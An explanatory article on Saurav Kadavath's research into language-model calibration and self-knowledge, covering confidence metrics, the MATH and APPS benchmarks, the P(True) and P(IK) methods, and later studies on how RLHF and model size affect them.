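# Saurav Kadavath on whether language models know what they know

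## Kadavath's Berkeley work: uncertainty, MATH and APPS

Saurav Kadavath is a machine-learning researcher who studied at the University of California, Berkeley, and then went to the AI company Anthropic. In 2022 he was the lead author of *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a paper on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model can judge an answer it has already given, and whether it can predict, before answering, that it will get a question right. They studied this because a system can't report its confidence honestly unless it can tell what it knows from what it doesn't.

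Kadavath was a Berkeley undergraduate from 2016 to 2020 and a master's student until 2021, according to his entry in LLMpeople, a third-party directory of AI researchers. DBLP, a computer-science bibliography, lists his papers from 2019 to 2023. Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, is the first author of the earliest paper and of three more from 2020 and 2021. From 2022 on, almost all the papers listed are from Anthropic, and several are about training AI assistants. Nearly all of this work has many authors (the 2022 paper on whether language models know what they know has 36), so it is rarely possible to tell which findings are Kadavath's own.

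The Berkeley papers deal with how to score a model's uncertainty and how to check by machine whether an answer is right, both of which the 2022 question depends on.

### Scoring a confidence

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to an answer being correct. Researchers can read it from the model's output probabilities, train a predictor to produce it, or ask the model to state it in words. They can judge how good the confidences are by comparing them with which answers were right. For example, a model might answer four questions with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and get the first two right and the last two wrong.

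The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Here it is (0.1² + 0.2² + 0.6² + 0.3²) / 4 = 0.125. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. It is the fraction of pairs, each made up of one correct and one wrong answer, in which the correct answer has the higher confidence. This is true of all four pairs here, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. Random ranking would average 0.5.

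A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers given 80% confidence should be correct. The four confidences are poorly calibrated. The top two average 0.85 but both answers are right, a gap of 0.15. The bottom two average 0.45 but both answers are wrong, a gap of 0.45. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of such gaps across groups of predictions, here (0.15 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.30, where 0 would be perfect. Four answers are far too few for a real estimate. Kadavath and colleagues sort their predictions into ten groups of equal size.

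Good calibration alone doesn't establish that a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that gave 0.5 to all four answers would have an ECE of 0, because half of them are right, but its AUROC would be 0.5, which makes its confidence useless for picking out the mistakes.

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and sampling means drawing each token at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. Temperature flattens or sharpens those probabilities before sampling; a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. A few-shot prompt includes some solved examples before the question, and a zero-shot prompt includes none. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a pretrained model, which has learned only to predict text, towards responses that people prefer.

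### Recognising the unfamiliar

Kadavath's first listed paper, *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2019), is about image classifiers. During training, the researchers rotated each image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and a separate output of the network (a "head") had to predict which rotation they had applied. The task is self-supervised because the program that rotates the images also supplies the labels, so nobody has to add them by hand. In the robustness experiments, the training objective was the usual classification error plus half the rotation error. The rationale is that a zebra's stripes look much the same either way up, so a network must learn something about shape to predict whether the zebra is upside down.

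The extra task made little difference on ordinary test images. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, was 94.7% without it and 95.5% with it. The task helped more when the images or training labels were corrupted. On images spoiled by noise, blur, fog and the like, it raised average accuracy from 72.3% to 76.9%. With training labels corrupted at a range of strengths, it cut average error from 27.4% to 21.8%. It also helped against adversarial attacks, which make tiny pixel changes chosen to fool the network. Accuracy under attack was zero with normal training and 44.8% with the standard defence of training on attacked images. Adding the rotation task to that defence raised it to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.7 points.

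The part closest to the later work concerns out-of-distribution inputs, meaning kinds of input not represented in the training data. A classifier trained on ten kinds of object will still assign one of its ten labels to a picture of a street number. The existing baseline treated an image as unfamiliar if the classifier's highest class probability was low. Hendrycks and colleagues combined a similar confidence score with a measure of how badly the network predicts the image's rotations, expecting it to do worse on unfamiliar images. Across eight kinds of out-of-distribution images, the average AUROC rose from 91.4% to 96.2%. All eight improved, though CIFAR-100, which has the same format as CIFAR-10 but different objects, remained the hardest at 90.9%.

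In a harder test, they trained each detector on one of 30 classes from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and tested how well it rejected images from the other 29. Their method averaged 85.7%, while a supervised detector trained on examples of outliers scored 56.1%, barely above chance.

Hendrycks (2022), who reprinted this paper in his dissertation, *Machine Learning Safety*, explains that such alarms are useful in practice because a system that detects an unusual case can pass it to a human or fall back on a safe policy. But a classifier can also misname a photograph of exactly the kind it trained on, and a rotation score won't necessarily catch that error. Testing whether a model can detect its own mistakes requires comparing its confidence with whether its answers are right, and in 2019 there were few hard tests that made this comparison easy for language models.

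### MATH: problems with one right answer

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from American high-school contests such as the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the AIME. They set aside 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and have difficulty levels from 1 to 5. In one, Tom has a red marble, a green marble, a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the question is how many different groups of two he can choose. (Seven.)

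Each MATH problem comes with a worked solution whose final answer is in a marked box. A program grades a model by comparing the answer in the model's box with the reference answer, without a judge or partial credit. To make this comparison workable, formatting rules require fractions to be in a standard form, treat 0.5 as equal to 1/2, and allow the factors of a polynomial in any order.

The drawback is that the grader ignores the reasoning. In an example from the paper, a GPT-2 model was asked for the smallest value of (a² + b²)/(a − b) when ab = 8, with a and b positive and a the larger. It wrote a string of false inequalities but still reached the correct answer, 8.

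Such luck didn't help much overall. Accuracies ranged from 3.0% to 6.9%. The best came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), after extra training on mathematics. It got around 15% of the easiest problems and 4% of the hardest. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and a few-shot prompt, got 5.2%. For comparison, six university students tried 20 of the problems in an hour without a calculator. One who dislikes mathematics got 8 right. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school pupils, got 18 and missed the other two through arithmetic slips. With only six people and 20 problems the comparison is rough, but the gap was large.

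Kadavath and his coauthors estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, the score of the student who dislikes mathematics, if accuracy kept rising in proportion to the logarithm of model size. The estimate can be reconstructed from their GPT-2 results, in which a fifteenfold increase in size raised accuracy by 1.5 points, or about 1.3 points for each factor of ten. Getting from 6.9% to 40% takes 33 points, or about 26 more factors of ten, starting from 1.5 billion parameters. Such a model would be more than 10²³ times the size of GPT-3. The researchers concluded that scale alone would not be enough and that the field needed new algorithms.

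The paper also contains a brief experiment on whether the model's confidence could expose its errors. Hendrycks and colleagues defined confidence as the average probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer. The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 was very poorly calibrated: its confidence was often close to 100%, though it was wrong more than nine times out of ten. Confidence was a weak signal of correctness, with an AUROC of 68.8%, meaning that a correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one about two times in three. The experiment addressed the same question as the 2022 paper, but on a smaller scale, with a small model and problems far too hard for it. Comparisons with the later results mean little because the models, tasks and ways of measuring confidence all differ.

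Within a few years, models had outperformed the scaling forecast. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 of 42 points on the IMO problems, a gold-medal score, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. That was a little over four years after the MATH paper, and IMO problems are much harder than most of those in MATH. In July 2026, two Chinese companies announced that their models had each scored 100% on that year's questions, according to an AFP story in The Standard, *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*. Scores on broader collections have been lower. *MathNet* (2026), released in April, contains 30,676 Olympiad-level problems from 47 countries. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the top score at release, 78.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 69.3%. Both models predate the July 2026 results.

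The forecast assumed that accuracy would stay on the 2021 curve, which it did not. The paper's call for new methods looks good in hindsight. When GPT-2 wrote out its steps before answering, its accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%, and the authors suspected that early mistakes were leading to more mistakes. But today's reasoning models work through problems at length before they answer, and the extra steps are a large part of their strength.

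### APPS: programs that pass their tests

Two months after MATH, much the same group published a counterpart for programming, APPS (Automated Programming Progress Standard), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021). It contains 10,000 problems from sites where programmers practise and compete, such as Codewars, AtCoder, Kattis and Codeforces, split evenly between training and testing. Each problem describes a task in plain English, in 293 words on average, and the model has to write a Python program that performs it. The group classed 3,639 problems as introductory (such as counting the vowels in a string), 5,000 as typical of a job interview, and 1,361 as competition level.

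APPS scores programs by running them, because two correct programs can look so different that comparing their text with a reference solution is unreliable. In the APPS paper, the smallest GPT-2 scored higher on BLEU, a standard measure of textual overlap, than GPT-Neo, an open model 27 times its size, on interview and competition problems, although GPT-Neo's programs worked more often. Each test case pairs an input with the output that a correct program should produce. The dataset has 131,777 test cases, with an average of 21.2 for each problem in the test half. One score is the average share of test cases passed. The other, strict accuracy, counts a problem as solved only if the program passes every case.

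By the strict measure, GPT-Neo, the best model tested, solved 3.9% of introductory problems, 0.57% of interview problems and no competition problems. With five attempts at each introductory problem, it solved 5.5%. GPT-3, given a few-shot prompt and no further training, solved three of 5,000 problems, and about 59% of its programs for introductory problems had syntax errors that stopped them from running.

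Some APPS problems have only two test cases, and when the possible outputs are just YES and NO, a wrong program can pass by guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues checked GPT-Neo's passing programs by hand and found that eight of 12 were wrong on problems with two tests, and one of six on problems with three. They report a false-positive rate below 1%, which is correct as they define it, because they divide the eight by all the two-test problems, nearly 900, that the model had not truly solved. That low rate is reassuring about the benchmark's total score, but the relevant figure for judging whether a particular passing program works on a two-test problem is eight out of 12. GPT-Neo's strict accuracy implies about 56 passes across the whole test set, so if the hand check covered the same run, at least nine of them, or about one in six, were false.

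Later scores suggest that the problem persisted as models improved. The 2025 survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* reports results on APPS and on APPS-ET, apparently a variant with extra tests. Four methods built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored between 18.7% and 35.7% on APPS and between 6.2% and 10.3% on APPS-ET. If the two versions contain the same problems, roughly 60 to 70% of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

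Tests can also reject correct programs. The APPS paper assumed that this doesn't happen, since its test cases come from coding sites with many users. But *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's Codex model, reports that Codex often found a correct solution that was too slow to pass. Rejecting a slow solution makes sense in a programming contest, where speed is part of the task, but it may be a mistake if the aim is to measure whether the model understood the problem.

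Models quickly surpassed the first APPS scores, even allowing for weak tests. Within months, Codex solved 4.14% of introductory problems on the first attempt and 25% when given a thousand attempts. By 2023, a method called CodeChain, running on GPT-4, had scored 71.1% on introductory problems, 55.0% on interview problems and 23.3% on competition problems, according to *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks*. In 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC, the top programming contest for universities, where the best human team solved 11, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*.

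### Why the answer key matters

The Brier score, AUROC and ECE all require each answer to be marked correct or incorrect, and marking thousands of answers has to be automated. The 2022 paper therefore relies on tasks of the same general type as MATH and APPS. Kadavath and colleagues used trivia questions, arithmetic, mathematical word problems, story completion and short Python functions, along with multiple-choice tests.

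It also means that any error in the answer key becomes an error in the measurement of self-knowledge. Suppose a model writes a faulty program, gives it a confidence of 0.2, and the program passes two weak tests. The squared gap between confidence and correctness should be 0.04, but it will be recorded as 0.64, so the model gets a worse score even though its low confidence was justified. A lucky answer on MATH is harder to classify, since the answer is right and only the reasoning behind it is wrong.

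"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" (2022) describes the eventual goal of training models to express calibrated confidence in long answers in ordinary conversation. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no boxed answer, as in MATH, or test cases, as in APPS, so the ones and zeros marking answers right or wrong would have to come from another source.

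## Calibration and P(True): can a model judge an answer it has given?

For the 2022 paper, Kadavath and colleagues used four of Anthropic's language models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. All four had the same design and were trained on 850 billion tokens of text, about 10% of it code. Except in one quick experiment, the models were pretrained with no RLHF. According to the paper's contribution statement, Kadavath and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, designed and carried out most of the experiments and drafted the text. Kadavath also built much of the software that ran the experiments. Other staff trained the models and ran the computing cluster.

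### Choosing a letter

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" begins with multiple-choice questions, where a model's confidence is easy to measure. Each option in the prompt has a letter, and the model's confidence in an option is the probability it assigns to that letter as the next token. In one example, the question is who the first US president was, and the options are (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) Michael Jackson.

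Having the model answer with a letter matters because the same answer can be worded in many ways. If the model had to write the answer out, it would split its probability between "Washington", "George Washington, the first US president" and other wordings, and no single figure would be its confidence in Washington. On BIG Bench, a large collaborative set of language-model tests, calibration was worse when models had to copy out the whole option.

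When questions came with lettered answer options, the largest models were well calibrated on BIG Bench, on the exam questions of MMLU, and even on TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and including five solved examples in the prompt improved it further. Accuracy also rose with size, but accuracy and calibration were not noticeably correlated across the BIG Bench tasks, so a model could do badly on a task and still give suitably low probabilities.

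A model can do all this by comparing the options with each other, without judging whether the best one is right. To test that, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy on MMLU fell sharply and calibration got much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and including 20 examples in the prompt didn't help.

Kadavath and colleagues then showed the model one proposed answer at a time and asked whether it was (A) True or (B) False. Half the proposals were correct answers and half were wrong options picked at random. In this format the largest model was again well calibrated, except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

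Both formats require judging whether an answer is right, not just better than the alternatives. The largest model could do this for single answers, so its trouble with "none of the above" can't simply come from lacking that ability. To pick "none of the above", a model has to reject every other option and then put the remaining probability on a letter whose text has nothing to do with the question. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because half the True/False proposals were correct, while "none of the above" is correct for only about a quarter of four-option questions, which makes a bias against it harder to overcome.

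Later models have the same weakness as the 2022 ones. *None of the Others* (2025) reports that a similar option cut accuracy by 10% to 92.5%, depending on the model, and by 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the English MMLU. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested three recent models, including GPT-6 Luna Decisions, on lists where "none of the above" was the only correct choice. The models chose it 93% to 100% of the time when the other options were random and obviously wrong, but only 7% to 37% of the time when the others were the original, more plausible wrong options from European Court of Human Rights cases.

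### P(True), step by step

The True/False format also works for questions without answer options. The researchers ask the model a question and sample an answer at temperature 1. They then show the model the question and that answer in a new prompt and ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A).

In a second version, the prompt also includes other answers sampled from the model, called "brainstormed ideas". One example asks who the third president of the United States was. The five samples are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington, and the model has to judge "James Monroe". Monroe was an early president, so the answer looks plausible by itself. It looks weaker next to the other samples, because the correct answer, Jefferson, appears twice among them. A wide spread of samples is also informative,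 as in another example that asks for 33 × 849 and lists five different products, all of them wrong.

Kadavath and colleagues tried this on five tasks without answer options, including the school word problems of GSM8k and the Python functions of HumanEval. Without examples from the task, the largest model separated its right answers from its wrong ones noticeably well, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. They were typically close to 0.5, and on arithmetic nearly all were above it, including those for wrong answers. Kadavath and colleagues call this setting zero-shot, although the prompt contained six examples they had written by hand.

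Twenty examples from the task mainly improved calibration and did less for AUROC. In other words, the model could already rank its answers fairly well, and the examples helped it give them more accurate probabilities. Brainstormed samples clearly helped on the tasks with short answers. Using both the examples and the samples gave the best Brier score on every task.

The samples helped less on GSM8k and HumanEval, where answers are long, probably because correct solutions rarely match word for word and the model can't just look for the most frequent answer.

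The most practical result is that answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct substantially more often than the model's answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that models' ability to check answers improves faster with size than their ability to produce them.

This measure doesn't count the correct answers that the filter rejects. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, and 30 of its answers pass the filter, 24 of them correct. Accuracy rises from 40% overall to 80% among the answers that pass, but the filter rejects 16 correct answers. The Brier score can also mislead, because the smallest models got nearly every programming problem wrong and could score very well just by giving every answer a P(True) near zero.

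### Why a model's own answers are harder to judge

The wrong options in the True/False test were written by people and picked at random, so many were easy to reject. A model's own wrong answer already had a high enough probability for the model to produce it. If a faulty association led the model to answer "James Monroe", the same association will probably lead it to judge that answer correct.

Kadavath and colleagues tested this by having models of each size judge answers from models of every size. Answers from smaller models were always easier to sort into right and wrong, whichever model was judging. Larger models were better judges, even of their own answers. So a larger model's mistakes are harder to spot, but in these experiments its improvement in judging more than made up for that.

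When these pretrained models judged an answer, it was just more text in the prompt, and nothing explicitly marked whether the model had written it. Chat assistants use a format that labels every message as the user's or the assistant's.

### Entropy, and why it fails on code

Kadavath and colleagues also tried signals that don't require a True/False question. The simplest was the average probability of the tokens in an answer, much like the confidence measure in the MATH paper. Another was entropy, which measures how varied a model's answers are. They sampled 200 answers to each question and estimated the entropy as the average of −log P(answer). The entropy is 0 if the model always gives the same answer, and log 8, or three bits, if it spreads its probability evenly over eight answers.

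Entropy measures how much a model's answers vary across samples. The idea was that a model repeats an answer it knows and varies one it is making up. This had some success on trivia, where questions the model got right had lower entropy on average. On HumanEval, however, entropy became a worse guide as models grew. Larger models solved harder problems but often wrote many different correct programs, which count as different answers when entropy is calculated. P(True) doesn't have this problem because the model judges one program at a time.

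Another solution is to group answers by meaning before measuring the spread. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 samples per question, grouped those with the same meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. In the president example, that would be 40% for Jefferson. Pretrained models were well calibrated by this measure on trivia and on mathematics answered without written steps, and size made little difference. The tests didn't include code, where grouping would require working out which programs do the same thing.

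Nakkiran and colleagues also suggest why pretraining produces calibration. Suppose a model gives its top answers 70% probability, but they are right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability away from them would make the model better at predicting text, which is what pretraining rewards. Pretraining should therefore remove the error, provided the model can predict the distribution of its answers before it starts writing. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this effect because it rewards good responses rather than accurate probabilities.

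### The RLHF objection

The main objection to the 2022 results is that the models people use have been through RLHF or something like it. Kadavath and colleagues raised this themselves. In their one experiment with RLHF models, calibration looked very poor, which they attributed to the training concentrating probability on whatever earns the most reward. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the calibration on three evaluations. With two options, that temperature turns a confidence of 99% into 86%, and 90% into 71%. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that changing the temperature couldn't fix, and they tested P(True) only on pretrained models.

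Later work confirms the damage to calibration and shows that it affects P(True) too. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six pretrained models with their assistant versions on MMLU. The assistants were more accurate, but the ECE of their letter choices was 0.158 higher on average. The ECE of P(True) was also higher for all six, by widely varying amounts. It rose from 0.19 to 0.23 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.02 to 0.65 for Gemma 3 4B.

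The chat format causes part of the trouble. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed assistants the same answer either as the assistant's own message or as part of the user's. P(True) averaged 0.158 higher when the answer appeared as the assistant's own. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the difference was 0.076. This bias is distinct from the difficulty that Kadavath and colleagues described, because the answer is identical in both cases and only the label changes. Moving the answer into the user's message before asking for a judgement is an easy way to reduce it.

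The evidence on temperature is mixed. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) reports that a higher temperature improved a Gemma model's calibration on yes/no questions about causes, but made less difference to a Qwen model. In *BALAR* (2026), the best temperature was above 1 for every model on one benchmark and below 1 for every model on another, so a value that works for one task may be wrong for the next. It seems lucky that one temperature worked for all three evaluations in the 2022 result.

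A more basic limit is that adjusting the temperature rescales confidences without changing their order, so AUROC stays the same (*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, 2026). It therefore can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the model is equally confident in both.

Something similar can happen to reasoning models, which developers often train with rewards only for correct final answers. *RL-ARC* (2026) tests an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. This kind of training left accuracy at 10%, but raised ECE from 0.75 to 0.84 and lowered AUROC from 0.57 to 0.51, almost chance. This looks like the kind of damage that Kadavath and colleagues warned about. Adding a reward for calibration instead brought ECE down to 0.28 and AUROC up to 0.65.

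One recent method of training for calibration resembles P(True). In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that when models write their confidence as a number, they use only a few values and often give right and wrong answers the same one. The researchers reserved two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and measured confidence by the probability of the first relative to the second. During training, they directly raised this relative probability when the answer was correct and lowered it when the answer was wrong. On mathematics and code, their method gave better calibration and accuracy than the alternatives they tested.

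Reasoning can also improve calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that reasoning models stated their confidence more accurately than other models when told to think through both the answer and how sure they were. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) also found better calibration on reasoning tasks, but less consistent gains on factual ones, and fewer "I don't know" answers from open models. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that more reasoning made models more confident in their mistakes on questions they got wrong however long they reasoned.

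### Does size still help?

In September 2026, Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, tested P(True) and eight other ways of scoring confidence on five models. Larger models were generally more accurate, but AUROC showed no systematic dependence on size. These are the results for P(True) alone, on general questions, academic subjects and medical entrance exams:

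| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (size not published) | 70.8% | 62.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.9% | 50.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.1% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 71.2% | 66.8% | 66.9% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 57.2% | 66.9% | 65.2% |

Ministral, with 3 billion parameters, outscored GPT-4.1 on two of the three datasets, although GPT-4.1 gave correct answers far more often. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored at chance on all three. P(True) missed useful information in the probability of its answer text, which reached an AUROC of 74% on the medical questions.

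This doesn't directly contradict the 2022 trend. Kadavath and colleagues compared four models that differed only in size, while these five also differ in how their developers trained them. A larger model also has to judge subtler mistakes, which could cancel out its better judgement. But the result means that a model's size or accuracy is a poor guide to whether its P(True) can be trusted.

*Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (Woo, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a more negative result. Thirteen models, mostly small open ones, wrote two solutions to each problem, chose the better one and stated their confidence in the choice. Three other language models then voted on which solution was better. Across 17,420 choices, average confidence was only half a percentage point higher when the model agreed with the vote than when it didn't. In 21 of 52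 combinations of model and dataset, average confidence was lower when the model agreed.

Woo and colleagues also show that average calibration error can be misleading. JiuZhang3.0-7B had the lowest ECE of six models they compared. About 54% of its confidences were near 50%, and roughly half of those choices were right. These confidences were well calibrated but didn't help in deciding which choices to trust. Another 44% of its confidences were near 98.5%, but only 58% of those choices were right.

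The test probably makes the models look worse than P(True) would, because it uses stated confidence and asks the model to compare two answers. If both solutions are correct, a "wrong" choice may only be one that the judges liked less. Restricting the analysis to unanimous votes makes the labels cleaner but doesn't remove that problem, and even then 38% of the choices made with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Anyone planning to act on a model's confident answers would need to measure that error rate directly, because average calibration error can be low even when confident answers are often wrong.

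## P(IK): can a model tell beforehand whether it knows the answer?

P(True) can only be estimated for an existing answer. Kadavath and colleagues also wanted to measure confidence before the model answers, so they trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know", meaning that the model will answer a given question correctly. If the question is who the third US president was, P(IK) is the probability that the model will name Thomas Jefferson, which is a fact about the model rather than about US history.

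### Training on 30 answers per question

The researchers first considered having the model state its confidence in words, in steps from 0% to 100%. They hoped that a few examples in the prompt would then help it on unfamiliar tasks, but early experiments showed no major gains. Instead they added a value head, an extra output that gives a single score rather than a prediction of the next token. Prompting alone can't get a useful score from an untrained head, so they trained it together with the whole model. They read the score at the last token of the question.

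To make the training labels, the researchers sampled 30 of the model's answers to each question at temperature 1 and marked each one right or wrong. For each right answer, they added a copy of the question to the training data with the label "I know", and for each wrong answer, they added a copy with the label "I don't know". A question that the model got right 20 times therefore has 20 "I know" labels and 10 "I don't know" labels.

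Training minimises the cross-entropy loss. If the model predicts a probability p, the loss is −log p for each "I know" label and −log(1 − p) for each "I don't know" label. The average over the 30 copies is

L(p) = −(2/3) log p − (1/3) log(1 − p).

The slope of the loss is −2/(3p) + 1/(3(1 − p)), which is zero when 2(1 − p) = p, so the loss is lowest at p = 2/3. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.637 at p = 2/3, 0.693 at p = 0.5 and 0.838 at p = 0.9. Training on the yes-or-no labels therefore pushes the prediction towards the share of answers that were right.

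That share measures success, which isn't always the same as knowledge. Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher who commented on a draft of the paper, gave the example of asking a model to name a composite integer from 1 to 100. A composite number can be split into smaller factors, like 12 or 35, and 74 of the 100 are composite. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three times in four, so its P(IK) should be about 0.75 even if it didn't know what "composite" meant.

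### From trivia to other tasks

Kadavath and colleagues trained their 52-billion-parameter model on trivia alone and tested it on new trivia questions and four other tasks: arithmetic, Python functions, GSM8k word problems, and LAMBADA, which asks for the missing last word of a story passage. They also trained a second version on trivia, arithmetic, Python and LAMBADA. Neither version was trained on GSM8k. For scoring, they counted a question as known if more than half of the model's sampled answers were right.

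| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8k | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |

After training on trivia alone, the model ranked questions better than chance on every task, though not by much on LAMBADA and GSM8k. It did better on arithmetic than on trivia itself, probably because the arithmetic set runs from one-digit to five-digit sums, so a question's difficulty is easy to see. Training on four tasks raised the AUROC on all five, including GSM8k. Larger models generally carried the skill over to new tasks better than smaller ones.

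Calibration carried over to other tasks much less well. P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions, but the trivia-trained model was mostly underconfident on other tasks. On LAMBADA it gave low scores to nearly everything, including questions it could answer. Its Brier score there was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting 0.5. On arithmetic, the trivia-trained model ranked questions very well but was poorly calibrated, and adding arithmetic to the training cut its Brier score by more than three-quarters. On GSM8k, training on more tasks improved calibration but turned underconfidence into overconfidence.

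So on a new kind of task, P(IK) could be of some use for choosing the least promising questions to send to a human. But before applying a fixed rule, such as answering only when P(IK) is above 0.5, a user would have to check how often the model is right on that task when P(IK) is near 0.5.

### Source texts and hints

The researchers trained P(IK) only on bare questions, but other information in the prompt also changed the score. The 52-billion-parameter model had a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. Putting a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised P(IK) to 78%. Across trivia questions, adding a relevant article raised the average score, and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in a short text.

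The researchers also added hints to GSM8k problems. In one problem, a class needs 400 points to go on a trip, and the hint works out each of four pupils' points and then how many more the class needs. P(IK) generally rose as the prompt included more of the hint. The bad hints were the model's own worked solutions that had reached a wrong answer. P(IK) was lower with these than with good hints, but still somewhat too high. Hints from a different problem lowered P(IK).

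The scores change when the model is given an article or a hint, which wouldn't happen if the predictor had only memorised which trivia topics the model is good at. This doesn't show that the new scores are accurate. Testing that would require comparing them with how often the model answered correctly with the same help.

### Self-knowledge or difficulty?

Most of these results have a simpler explanation than self-knowledge. Some questions are hard for almost every model, so a predictor could do well just by learning to recognize hard questions. A relevant article would also make a question easier for almost any model. Kadavath and colleagues raised this objection and ran two experiments to test it.

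The researchers used two models, A and B, each with 12 billion parameters and the same design but different pretraining data. A was pretrained on four repeats of a high-quality dataset, and B on one copy of that dataset mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They trained each model to predict its own success on trivia, then looked only at test questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A got 650 of these right and B got the other 826.

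A's P(IK) averaged 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. B's averaged 0.477 on the questions that only B got right and 0.409 on those that only A got right. Each model gave higher scores to the questions it could answer, so P(IK) must contain some information about the particular model. If both had learned only general difficulty, they should have agreed on which set was easier. But the gaps are only about 0.06, even on questions chosen because only one model got them right.

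The result also doesn't show where that information comes from. A might have learned from its training labels that it is good at geography and bad at sport, and another model could learn the same thing from the same labels. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore trained both A and B to predict A's results, and then both to predict B's. A and B predicted A's results almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.8633 and 0.8631. B did better than A at predicting B's results, with an AUROC of 0.8717 against 0.8460.

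Averaging the two comparisons cancels out any difference in how well the two models predict in general, and leaves an advantage of about 0.013 for a model predicting its own correctness. With only two models, this is weak evidence that a model has access to information about itself beyond its record of right and wrong answers. The other model could predict almost as well.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) ran a similar swap with two larger models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They trained each to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer MMLU exam questions correctly. The two predicted either model's results about equally well. In the example they highlight, accuracy was 77.6% with Llama as the predictor and 78.2% with Qwen, and they conclude that models have little or no privileged knowledge of their own correctness. But these accuracies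 are a weak test, because Llama got 78.3% of MMLU questions right and Qwen 83.5%, so always predicting success would have scored at least as well.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal activity or another model's as it processed the question. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On the full test sets, a model's own activity gave little or no advantage over another's. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a sign that one model knows an answer is usually a sign that another does too. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, the results for facts and mathematics differed.

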